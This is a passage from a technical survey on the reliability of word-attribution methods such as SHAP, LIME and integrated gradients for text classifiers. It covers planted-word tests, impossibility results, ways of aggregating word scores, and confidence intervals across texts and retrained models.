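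The results are weaker for the internal features of a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 such features and compared the scores with the effect of changing each feature's strength. The scores predicted the size of the effect moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for two types of classifier, but they did not predict its direction, for which neither correlation differed significantly from zero. Words may well be easier to score than internal features, but this result is a reason to check the sign of a SHAP value by editing the text.

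A developer can check how well KernelSHAP works on a particular classifier by repeating the planted-token test on it. This takes one extra round of fine-tuning, or two if the classifier has not yet been fine-tuned on the original data. The test also shows whether enough subsets were sampled, because too few would push even a planted token down the ranking.

### A planted-word test with poor results

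Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar test with a very different outcome. They inserted a word into 30% of the SST-2 training sentences, "dragon" if the sentence was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. They then counted how often each method gave the planted word the top score. A simple gradient score ranked it first in 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

Bastings and colleagues attribute these results to the way the scores were computed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had averaged the entries of each token's gradient vector to get a single signed score. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, so a token could score near zero even if the classifier were very sensitive to it. For example, a gradient with the entries 3, −3, 1 and −1 has an average of zero, although its norm is about 4.5.

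This explanation is probably right but incomplete. In Bastings and colleagues' test on SST-2, the averaged gradient still had a precision of 0.41, more than three times the 12.1%. The labels may account for some of the difference. Pezeshkpour and colleagues kept the original labels, so "dragon" only added evidence for the sentiment the sentence already expressed. The classifier could often have made the same prediction from words like "delightful", and a faithful method would then give those words much of the credit. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier image test, in which a model could recognise dogs and birds equally well from either the animal or the background alone, so no one could tell which of the two should receive the attribution.

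### Adding the training examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test a combination of word attribution and instance attribution. Instance attribution scores training examples instead of words, and retrieves those that most influenced a prediction. One version estimates how much the prediction would change if a training example had been given more weight in training. A simpler version finds training examples whose internal vectors are close to that of the text being classified. Either way, the analyst gets a list of whole texts and has to guess what they have in common.

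The combined method then searches the retrieved examples for the words responsible. It can score each word with a gradient and count which words most often score highest, or it can train a small logistic regression on word counts to separate the most influential examples from the least influential, and report the words with the largest weights. The logistic regression, combined with the vector comparison, identified "dragon" or "lizard" in 99.0% of cases. The other combinations did so in between 30.1% and 67.0% of cases.

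On real IMDB reviews with a rating in the text, the best combination ranked a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for 99% of reviews, compared with 78% for integrated gradients and 64% for the simple gradient. Two of the six combinations did worse than the simple gradient.

The combination can also reveal patterns that scoring the words of a single text would not. Classifiers trained on MNLI tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. In a test set built to exploit this tendency, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so highlighting words in such a pair cannot reveal the overlap. The retrieved training pairs also contain words that the two sentences don't share. With the best combination, the top word in those pairs occurred in both sentences 80.9% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen word would 16.7% of the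 time.

In a user study, nine graduate students looked for planted adjectives, first names and pronouns in a sentiment classifier. They saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews at a time and could try their own inputs. They identified 47.0% of the planted words with a combined method, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 3.7% with training examples alone. With so few participants, the gap between the first two could be due to chance. The combined method requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

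### Shortcuts that the analyst does not suspect

The students knew there was something to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the analyst does not know this. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and compared them with normal classifiers. The classifiers judged bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or named dog breeds. The researchers counted a classifier as reliant on a signal if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of predictions to the class associated with it, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

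The four gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag in classifiers that relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it in classifiers that ignored it, which would give the analyst a false alarm. They had trouble with the blur even when the experimenters knew about it. When the images did not contain the signal, the scores did not clearly show that the classifier was faulty.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 3 if they saw any of three kinds of explanation and 4 if they saw none, so no group clearly rejected it. Among those who were warned, only one group clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That group saw explanations from a method that measures how much a classifier relies on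 a concept the user has named.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They showed that the similarity measure used for the image results is hard to interpret, because maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000. They instead trained a second classifier to tell from an attribution map whether the image classifier relied on a planted signal. On a dataset of simple shapes, the second classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class that did not contain the signal, it was right 84 to 90% of the time.

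This is only a partial answer. Training the second classifier required dozens of image classifiers already known to be faulty, which an analyst who doesn't suspect a problem would not have. Cardozo and colleagues also concede that people often cannot see the information in the maps.

Spurious signals are somewhat easier to find in text than in images, although false alarms remain a problem. An analyst who scores a whole dataset will score any texts in it that contain the spurious word, and a director's name near the top of a list of words is easier to notice than a slight blur in an image. Word scores will probably miss shortcuts that aren't tied to a particular word, such as the length or style of a text.

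### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of these failures are unavoidable for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

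A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the input ranges from −1 to 1, and its score is the output at its present value minus a baseline, the average output over that range. If the output is 1 and flat around the present value but averages 0 over the range, the score is 1, even though small changes to the input have no effect. The score can also be 0 where small changes to the input have a large effect, if the output rises steeply at the present value but equals the average there.

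Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any score, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. It follows that any test for reliance on a feature that uses only these scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting that a model relies on a word when it does, and specificity is the probability of finding no reliance when it does not. Each is taken for the model that gives the lowest probability. In this worst case, the attribution scores are no better than random guessing.

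They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, using ten neural networks per dataset. The task was to identify which features changed the output most when varied by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard, however, because each feature was a single pixel.

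The theorem is a weaker objection to word scores than it sounds, because it concerns small changes to inputs that can take many values, while a word in a Shapley calculation is either present or masked. If a text had only one word, that word's score would be exactly the effect of masking it. With several words, interactions can make the score differ from that effect, as in the three-word example, where the Shapley value and leave-one-out score for "good" had opposite signs. The theorem also matters if a developer wants to know what would happen if another name replaced "Spielberg", since the score only compares "Spielberg" with a mask.

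*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that for some classifiers, Shapley values rank features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones, but this does not show that such classifiers are common. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can succeed. This supports examining phrases as well as words.

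*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. In simulations with two equally important features, their order flipped about half the time, however strong the correlation. If "Steven" and "Spielberg" nearly always occur together, retraining a classifier may therefore change which of the two names it relies on, making the old ranking out of date.

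Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. Their general procedure takes many evaluations, roughly 20,000 in one example that tests whether a model is sensitive to ten features. Asking about a single suspicious word is a much narrower question, which a developer can answer by replacing the word in real texts and recording the predictions.

### Scores that change when the wording does

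Another objection is that harmless rewording can change the scores. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) give the example "press the delete key", which a classifier labelled negative with a probability of 0.99. After they changed "press" to "hit", the probability was still 0.95, but the correlation between the old and new word scores was −0.05.

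They searched for such cases with a program that first identifies the words whose removal changes the scores most. A language model then proposes 15 replacements for each word, and the program keeps the one that changes the scores most without changing the predicted label. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and attention, but not SHAP or LIME, on BERT, RoBERTa and four other kinds of classifier. The results show how much the scores can change, rather than how much they usually change when someone rewords a sentence.

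Some of the changes in scores may also be correct. The drop from 0.99 to 0.95 is about 1.7 units in log-odds, so the classifier did not treat "press" and "hit" alike, and faithful scores should reflect that. In another example, the program changed "week" to "playoffs" and "streak" to "steelers", the name of a football team, in a sports headline. The label stayed the same, but the new words are strong evidence for it and should draw attribution away from the other words. Ivankay and colleagues assume that similar texts with the same prediction should have similar explanations, which is reasonable only if the classifier processes the texts similarly.

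An analyst can separate the two causes by masking the same word in both versions of a sentence. If masking changes the log-odds by a similar amount in both but the attribution scores differ, the difference comes from the attribution method. If masking changes the log-odds by different amounts, the classifier is sensitive to the wording, and one sentence is too little evidence to decide how much the word matters.

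## Combining scores into one number per word

A word that occurs in 300 reviews has at least 300 local scores, but ranking it against other words requires a single global score. The analyst has to decide which tokens count as the same word and how to combine the scores of all that word's occurrences. Either decision can move a word from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Joining word pieces

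For additive methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, the natural way to score a word is to add the scores of its tokens, because the word scores then have the same total as the token scores. For example, DistilBERT's tokeniser splits "lovable" into two tokens, which together raise a review's log-odds by 2.385 in SHAP's *text plot*, a notebook on IMDB reviews. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) and *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) both add token scores in this way.

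Zafar and colleagues averaged the scores of a word's pieces, rather than adding them, when they prepared highlighted texts for a survey of readers. Their tokeniser split "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", so the word's score was a third of the pieces' total. Averaging lowers the scores of unusual words, which tend to have the most pieces. These words include many names, so averaging is a poor rule for finding spurious words.

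The sum of gradient norms isn't meaningful, and it favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. *Learning to Explain* (2026) avoids this bias by taking the highest score among the pieces. Another option is to concatenate the gradients of all the pieces and take the norm of the resulting vector. Two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 then give a score of 5, compared with 7 for the sum and 4 for the maximum.

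Even with Shapley values, adding the scores of a word's pieces can give a different result from treating the word as one player. Suppose a classifier subtracts 3 from the log-odds only when "not" and both pieces of "lovable" are present. Each of the three tokens gets −1, so the sum for "lovable" is −2, twice the score of "not". If the analyst always masks the two pieces together, "not" and "lovable" get −1.5 each. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that an interaction between two features from different groups makes no difference, but interactions among three or more features can. Split words probably cause many of these larger interactions, because a classifier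 often needs all the pieces to recognise the word.

Masking whole words from the start is therefore better where the software allows it, and it leaves fewer units to score. In *GrammarSHAP*, Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues (2022) extended KernelSHAP to groups of tokens. Their method took 183 seconds per text on a laptop, compared with 3,554 seconds for scoring single tokens and adding up the scores. But it also replaced missing words with [MASK] instead of words from other texts, which they credit with a sixtyfold speed-up, so the comparison doesn't show how much time grouping saved.

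### Deciding what counts as the same word

Some models, including the DistilBERT in SHAP's notebook, convert all text to lower case, so merging "Good" with "good" loses nothing. RoBERTa keeps capitals, so merging can lose information. For example, one film in the notebook has a main character named Bolt, and merging his name with the ordinary word "bolt" would hide a possible spurious word. A compromise is to merge capitalised forms only at the start of a sentence.

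Inflected forms raise a similar problem. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023), the top ten words for one class of toy reviews include "love", "loves" and "loved". Merging them would free two places and base the score on more occurrences. But merging "star" with "stars" would mix mentions of actors with ratings such as "3 stars out of 10". *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that someone can manipulate a feature's rank in tabular data by choosing how to group its values, for example into age brackets. Merging word forms allows the same manipulation, so it is safer to set the merging rules before looking at the ranking.

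The analyst also has to decide how to treat a word that occurs several times in one text. If repeating a word doesn't change the classifier's output, the word's effect is split among its occurrences, and averaging over them understates its influence. Repetition had almost no effect in the transformers tested by Leemann and colleagues. Adding up the word's scores within each text first, as Havaldar and colleagues do in one version of their method, recovers the full effect, but a positive and a negative use in the same text partly cancel.

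### Sums, means and ranks

Havaldar and colleagues write the two most common global scores as one formula:

g(w) = C(w) × Σ |φ|

where the sum runs over all occurrences of word w. If C(w) is 1, the result is the sum of absolute values. If C(w) is 1 divided by the number of occurrences, it is the mean absolute value. The signed mean is the same average without the absolute value bars.

Suppose "not" scores +1.2, −1.2, +0.8 and −0.8 in four reviews, because it raises the log-odds of a positive label in phrases like "not bad" and lowers them in phrases like "not good". Its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is 1.0, so it is missing from a list of top words ranked by the size of the signed mean but may come first in one ranked by mean absolute value. Both results are correct, because the classifier relies heavily on "not" but the word doesn't favour either label overall. The scores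 for "but" in SHAP's tutorial also differ in sign, with +0.76 in one review and −1.739 and +0.096 in another. Their signed mean is −0.29 and their mean absolute value is 0.87.

The table compares "not" with three other words, all with invented scores:

| Word | Scores | Sum of absolute values | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | +0.02 in 200 reviews, −0.02 in 200 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.02 |
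| not | +1.2, −1.2, +0.8, −0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Spielberg | +0.3 in ten reviews | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| zither | +0.9 in one review | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each measure ranks a different word first, and none of those words is "Spielberg". The sum favours frequent words. In SHAP's notebook it makes the token "a" look very important, partly because "a" is so common. Both means favour words that occur once or twice. If the analyst drops words with fewer than four occurrences, "Spielberg" comes first by signed mean. A spurious name often pushes the prediction in the same direction each time, so the signed mean with a minimum count is usually the better measure for finding one.

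The mean absolute value also turns noise into apparent influence. Suppose a word has no effect, but sampling error gives its scores a standard deviation of 0.3. With more reviews, the signed mean approaches zero, while the mean absolute value stays near 0.24. Still, only the mean absolute value can detect a word like "not", whose positive and negative scores cancel in the signed mean. It therefore makes sense to report both means and the number of occurrences, as Ghosh does. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) also ranks words by absolute value, but takes it after averaging, so a word like "not" would still get zero.

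Averages also depend on which texts they include. LIME explanations often list only the strongest words of each text. *NormLime* (2019) averages a feature's absolute weights only over the explanations that use it. If "also" occurs in 100 texts but appears in only five explanations, with a weight of 0.5 in each, this kind of average is 0.5, while an average over all 100 texts is 0.025. The second average better reflects the word's usual influence.

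A word can be summarized by the share of texts in which it ranks among the top k, without averaging its scores. One extreme score cannot dominate this share, and it suits gradient norms, whose scale can vary between texts. But it depends on the other words in each text. A name that always adds 0.3 will reach the top five in a bland review and miss it in a review full of words like "superb", and in a five-word text every word is in the top five. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) points out that counts of top-ranked words also reflect the attribution method's bias toward certain kinds of words or positions. It measures this bias by comparing the counts from different methods on the same model. An analyst can make the same comparison for a suspicious word.

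### Fixing the target class

A signed average makes sense only if every score refers to the same class. Most earlier studies explained the class the model predicted, according to *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022). Suppose "dull" lowers the log-odds of a positive label by 1 in each of four reviews, and the classifier labels two of them negative and two positive. Scores for the predicted class are then +1 in the negative reviews, where "dull" supports the prediction, and −1 in the positive ones, where it opposes it, so the signed mean is zero even though the word has the same effect in all four reviews.

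SHAP's tutorial avoids this by selecting the scores for the positive class before averaging. With two classes, an analyst can also repair existing log-odds scores by reversing the sign wherever the prediction was negative. With more classes, the scores for one class don't determine the others, so the analyst has to compute those separately.

Once the target is fixed, averaging a word's scores separately for each predicted label can reveal differences that a single average hides. If the two positive scores of "not" came from reviews the model labelled positive and the two negative scores from reviews it labelled negative, the averages are +1.0 and −1.0. Small differences between the averages are less informative, because a neutral word can pick up part of its neighbours' effect, and those neighbours tend to be favourable in one group and unfavourable in the other.

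### Common words against rare words

LIME's inventors ranked words by the square root of the summed absolute scores, which gives the same order as the sum. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared this with the mean absolute score and with a third score, which multiplies the square root by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is high if a word's influence is concentrated in one class and low if it is spread over many. They removed words from each text in the order of the global ranking and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The square root did only slightly better than a random order, and the other two did much better. The mean did slightly better than the third score on a two-class sentiment task, and the third score did slightly better on newsgroup posts with 20 topics. They explained only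 the predicted class for each text, so a word that was decisive for one topic could get a low mean because it mattered little in posts on other topics.

Mor and colleagues found almost the opposite. They used Anchor, which labels a word an anchor if keeping it is nearly always enough to preserve the prediction. For each class, they counted how often a word was an anchor (A⁺) and how often it was not (A⁻), and compared four scores:

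- the square root, √A⁺
- the average, A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)
- the square root weighted by concentration in one class, as in van der Linden and colleagues' third score
- a probability-based score, which with their settings ranks words by 2a − b, where a is the word's share of all anchor occurrences in the class and b its share of all other occurrences

The probability-based score comes from a model in which half of the anchors are mistakes and have the same distribution as ordinary words. Subtracting b corrects for the anchors that a common word gets by accident. An invented class with 1,000 anchor occurrences and 50,000 others shows the effect:

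| Word | Anchor | Not anchor | Square root | Average | Probability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 60 | 40 | 7.7 | 0.60 | 0.119 |
| the | 10 | 2,490 | 3.2 | 0.004 | −0.030 |
| castle | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The real lists follow this pattern. For one class of home and kitchen reviews, the average ranked "castle", "boys" and "visited" highest, while the square root's top ten included "and", "my" and "I". The probability-based list had neither kind of word. On tweets about the coronavirus, "corona" ranked 15th by the square root and about 750th by the probability-based score.

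When Mor and colleagues removed each list's top 20 words from the texts, the average did worst and the other three scores were about equal. This conflicts with the results of van der Linden and colleagues, probably because the tests differed. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text, which favored scores that rank the words within a text well. Mor and colleagues left a text unchanged if it contained none of the 20 words, so a list of rare words could change only a few texts. Their test is more relevant for a first look at a classifier, since a short list should cover the words that matter most across the dataset.

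The top words did influence the classifier. When Mor and colleagues added "I bought hand sanitizers" to tweets without a positive label, accuracy fell by 44%, but when they added the same sentence without "hand", it fell by only 2%. However, the probability-based score is weak at finding rare influential words. A name that occurs in ten reviews and determines the prediction in all of them still gets a low score, because ten occurrences are a small share of the total. Mor and colleagues also tried the average with a minimum of five occurrences, a simple way to keep such names on the list while removing words like "castle".

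### Clustering texts by their influential words

A single number per word also hides combinations, such as the tokens of a rating like "3 / 10". Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore group the texts before they summarise the words. They represent each text as a vector that contains, for each vocabulary item, the largest gradient norm among that item's occurrences in the text. They keep the five largest entries, set the rest to zero and scale the vector to a length of 1. They then cluster the vectors with k-means.

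They applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative. Four of the five clusters had top words such as "terrible" and "worst". The top tokens of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a numerical rating, and it held half of the 245 reviews that had a rating. Most of the rated reviews outside it had at most one digit among their five top tokens, so the classifier probably relied less on the rating in those reviews. Clustering the same reviews by the classifier's summary vector barely separated out the ones with ratings, which made up 12% of the best cluster and 10% of all the reviews.

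Ebert and colleagues also ranked words by averaging these vectors over all toxic comments in a set of Wikipedia comments. A comment without the word counts as zero, so this average favours common words, much as a sum does. Inserting one of the top ten words into harmless comments raised the probability of a toxic label by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for words chosen for their statistical association with the toxic label. A plot of the vectors also showed a group of automatically generated comments beginning with "redirect talk", which the classifier apparently treats as a strong sign of harmlessness.

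The vectors contain no information about word order, text length or position, so clustering them cannot find shortcuts that depend on these. If the scores are gradient norms, the vectors also have no signs. Clustering is most useful as a supplement to a word list, for finding patterns that the list splits across separate entries.

### Content words and small differences in frequency

Classifiers can exploit tiny differences in how often words like "also" appear in the two classes. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) studied a BERT model that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to the Moderates or the Social Democrats. The model was right 78% of the time, while two people who classified 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time. This suggests that the model used patterns people don't notice.

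One study of Swedish political speeches took the ten strongest words in each speech's LIME explanation and assigned each to one of two parties by the sign of its score. A word could appear on both parties' lists, as the Swedish word for "the budget bill" did. The study dropped words found in only one or two speeches and sorted the rest in two ways. The first method divides a word's summed LIME scores by its number of occurrences, which ranks common words low unless they matter often. For the Moderates, it put "left-wing government" and "benefits dependency" near the top and "as" and "one" at the bottom. The second method uses word embeddings trained on general Swedish text instead of the scores. It sorts words along the direction in which their embeddings vary most, which roughly separated political terms from general vocabulary.

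The model was right on 88% of the speeches whose explanations consisted mainly of political terms, and on 79% of the others. The first group had only 211 speeches, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The gap doesn't prove that relying on common words causes errors, since speeches about taxes or unemployment may be easier to classify.

Neither kind of sorting separates relevant words from spurious ones. A director's name is a content word, so it would rank near "left-wing government" and far from "as". A common word like "as" may reflect a real difference between the parties or, as Saynova and colleagues warn, the habits of one frequent speaker. An analyst looking for spurious words should therefore check both ends of the list.

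## How certain a word's average influence is

A word's global score would be different if the analyst had used other texts or a separately trained copy of the classifier. Suppose 25 reviews in a set of film reviews each contain "Tuesday" once. The word's scores for the positive label have a mean of +0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The standard error is 0.60 / √25 = 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54. The interval excludes zero, which suggests that the classifier treats a day of the week as evidence of a positive review. But this conclusion depends on the interval, which leaves out some kinds of variation and doesn't account for how many other words the analyst tested.

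### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator sampling | The random orders or subsets used to estimate each score | More runs per text |
| Context | The words around each occurrence | More occurrences |
| Choice of texts | Topic, author and style, which all occurrences in a text share | More texts |
| Retraining | Starting weights, the order of the training texts and other random elements of training | More trained models |

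Suppose R models score the same D texts, each text contains the word k times, and each score uses m random orders. The variance of the overall mean is then roughly

variance = σ²(model) / R + σ²(text) / D + σ²(context) / (D × k) + σ²(sampling) / (R × D × k × m)

where each σ² is the variance that one source would cause by itself. More orders reduce only the last term, while more texts reduce every term except the first. The formula leaves out combined effects, such as a retrained model that relies on the word only in certain kinds of text.

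The standard deviation of 0.60 for "Tuesday" comes from a single model and mixes the other three sources. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, deal with a similar mixture when they measure how much each data provider contributes to a trained model. They draw new data many times and estimate Shapley values for each draw. They point out that the variance between draws also includes the error from sampling the orders. For word scores, an analyst can remove this error by subtraction:

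real variance = observed variance − average squared standard error of the single scores

If each score for "Tuesday" has a standard error of 0.3, the real variance is 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. Exact Shapley values would lower the standard error of the mean only from 0.12 to 0.10. Doubling the number of orders per text would lower it to 0.11, but using the same computing time to score 25 more reviews that contain the word would lower it to 0.085.

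Some published intervals cover only the uncertainty from the estimator's sampling. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP. They give each local score a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability. The intervals are computed from the linear regression's error in fitting the classifier's outputs, so they need no extra runs of the classifier. In tests, 95% intervals computed from 100 altered inputs contained the score computed from 10,000 altered inputs 91 to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88 to 98% for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset.

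These results are good, but they come from tabular data and images, and the intervals may be less accurate for text. The photographs had only 20 regions to score, while a review can have more words than the 100 altered inputs. The method can also predict how many more runs an input needs for an interval of a given width. For images of the digit 4, this number ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so using the same number of runs for every text probably wastes many of them.

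Prompted generative models add another source of variation because they can answer the same prompt differently. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in companies' annual reports from 0 to 10, and divided the rating among the headings of the risk section. They repeated the calculation 30 times and reported means with 95% intervals. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, "Credit Risks" received 4.04 (3.92 to 4.15) and "Market and Liquidity Risks" 2.75 (2.65 to 2.85). Six headings have only 64 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all, so the differences between runs presumably come from the model's answers.

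The order of these two headings is clear, but the next three, with means between 0.96 and 1.02, have overlapping intervals and could be in any order. The intervals apply only to one report, one prompt and one model, and more runs would narrow them but not make them apply more widely. They also don't measure whether the ratings are accurate. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, got an average rating of 10.0 for its report, and Wells Fargo's report for 2024 got the same average.

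### Resampling whole texts

The standard error of 0.12 assumes that the 25 scores are independent, which is reasonable if they come from 25 unrelated reviews. Suppose instead that they come from five reviews with five occurrences each, perhaps because the film takes place on a Tuesday. Scores from one review share an author, a topic and many of the surrounding words, so they tend to be similar. If two scores from the same review have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean increases by a factor of

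1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With k = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error rises to 0.21, and the 25 occurrences give about as much information as eight independent ones. The interval now runs from −0.11 to 0.71, and it should be wider still because there are only five reviews.

Bootstrapping single occurrences has the same problem, because it treats them as unrelated and again gives a standard error of about 0.12. The analyst should instead draw whole texts with replacement, keeping every occurrence in each text, until the new sample has as many texts as the original dataset. The analyst then recomputes the word's global score and repeats the process, say, 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The same resamples can be used for every word.

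Sometimes even whole texts are too small a unit to resample. Reviews of one film share the names of its actors and characters, and speeches by one politician share that person's habits, so it may be better to resample films or speakers. The bootstrap is also unreliable for very rare words. If a word occurs in only three texts, about 5% of the resamples will not contain it, and many others will contain just one of the three texts, sometimes more than once.

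### One model or the training recipe

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the classifier five times with different random seeds, and each model scores the same 25 reviews. The mean scores for "Tuesday" are 0.62, 0.05, 0.41, −0.02 and 0.44. Their average is again 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.27 and a standard error of 0.12. With only five values, the standard deviation is uncertain, so a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 from the t-distribution instead of 1.96. The interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.64.

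The first interval applies to this model, and the second applies to the training recipe, meaning the architecture, data and settings. A developer who wants to know whether a deployed classifier relies on "Tuesday" needs the first interval. A researcher who claims that fine-tuning on these reviews teaches classifiers to rely on the word needs the second, as does a developer who retrains the classifier every month. Two of the five models hardly use the word, so the fault could disappear in the next version and return in the one after.

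A third question is whether the word predicts the label in the world, regardless of any model. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) distinguish between importance in a fitted model and importance in the population, and study the second because they want to know which patients benefit from a treatment. Importance in the fitted model is the right quantity for debugging a classifier, because a word can predict the label well in the population and still have no effect on that classifier.

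The t-interval across the five models doesn't account for variation from the choice of texts, because all five models scored the same reviews. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for variation from both models and texts. In each round, it draws models with replacement, separately draws test examples with replacement, and averages the drawn models' results on those examples. If each pretrained model has been fine-tuned several times, the method first averages the results across its fine-tuning runs, following a recommendation by the statisticians Field and Welsh for grouped data.

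An experiment on gender bias shows why the choice of models and the choice of test items both matter. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of using text with swapped pronouns to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Training on this text from the beginning seemed to reduce a measure of bias by 0.06 more than adding it at the end. The p-value, the share of resamples in which this advantage disappeared, was 0.005 when they resampled only the models, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. Ignoring the choice of occupations would have led to a claim of clear improvement that the data did not support.

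The models in that experiment also differed in their pretraining. Without any swapped text, the bias measure ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Most developers download one published version of BERT and repeat only the fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for other pretrained models. Few could repeat the pretraining as well, since one run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

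### How much scores change after retraining

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model of the BERT family, 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They computed relevance propagation scores for two short news texts. The correlation between different models' scores was 0.15 for the first text and 0.39 for the second. Comparing only the 100 models with the most similar accuracy gave almost the same correlations, so differences in accuracy do not explain the disagreement.

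In another article, two of the models gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third gave them to "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three labelled the article correctly. An analyst with only one of these models might conclude that either style or political vocabulary identifies news, depending on the model. A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features gave the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

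Bogaert and colleagues report bootstrap intervals of 0.09 to 0.21 and 0.34 to 0.45 for the two correlations. These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of texts, and two texts are too few to show what is typical. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested what makes scores more or less stable, again with 200 models per task. In the simplest task, ten-word sentences in one class contained "John" and those in the other contained "James". The models learned the task perfectly, and their scores agreed almost completely and placed nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered the agreement slightly.

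When a random word replaced "James", only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still made no errors, but the scores for that class became less stable because no word in the text accounted for the prediction. Each model's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the average over the other models. The scores of two individual models would correlate at only about 0.5, because if two models' scores correlate at r, each correlates at about √r with the average of many models.

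Loncour and colleagues found larger differences between real tasks. Scores were more stable for separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, where accuracy was 99.8%, than for separating news from opinion. They suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies, though the tasks also differed in language and text length. If they are right, a word that almost always appears with one label should influence every retrained model, while a weak cue such as "Tuesday" may influence only some.

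Other studies compare the top 25% of tokens, usually by dividing the number of tokens two lists share by the number that appear in either list. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers added for classification. Across four datasets and four encoders, the average overlap was 68% for the gradient norm, 65% for SHAP and 56% for integrated gradients. An overlap of 65% means the two lists share almost four fifths of their tokens.

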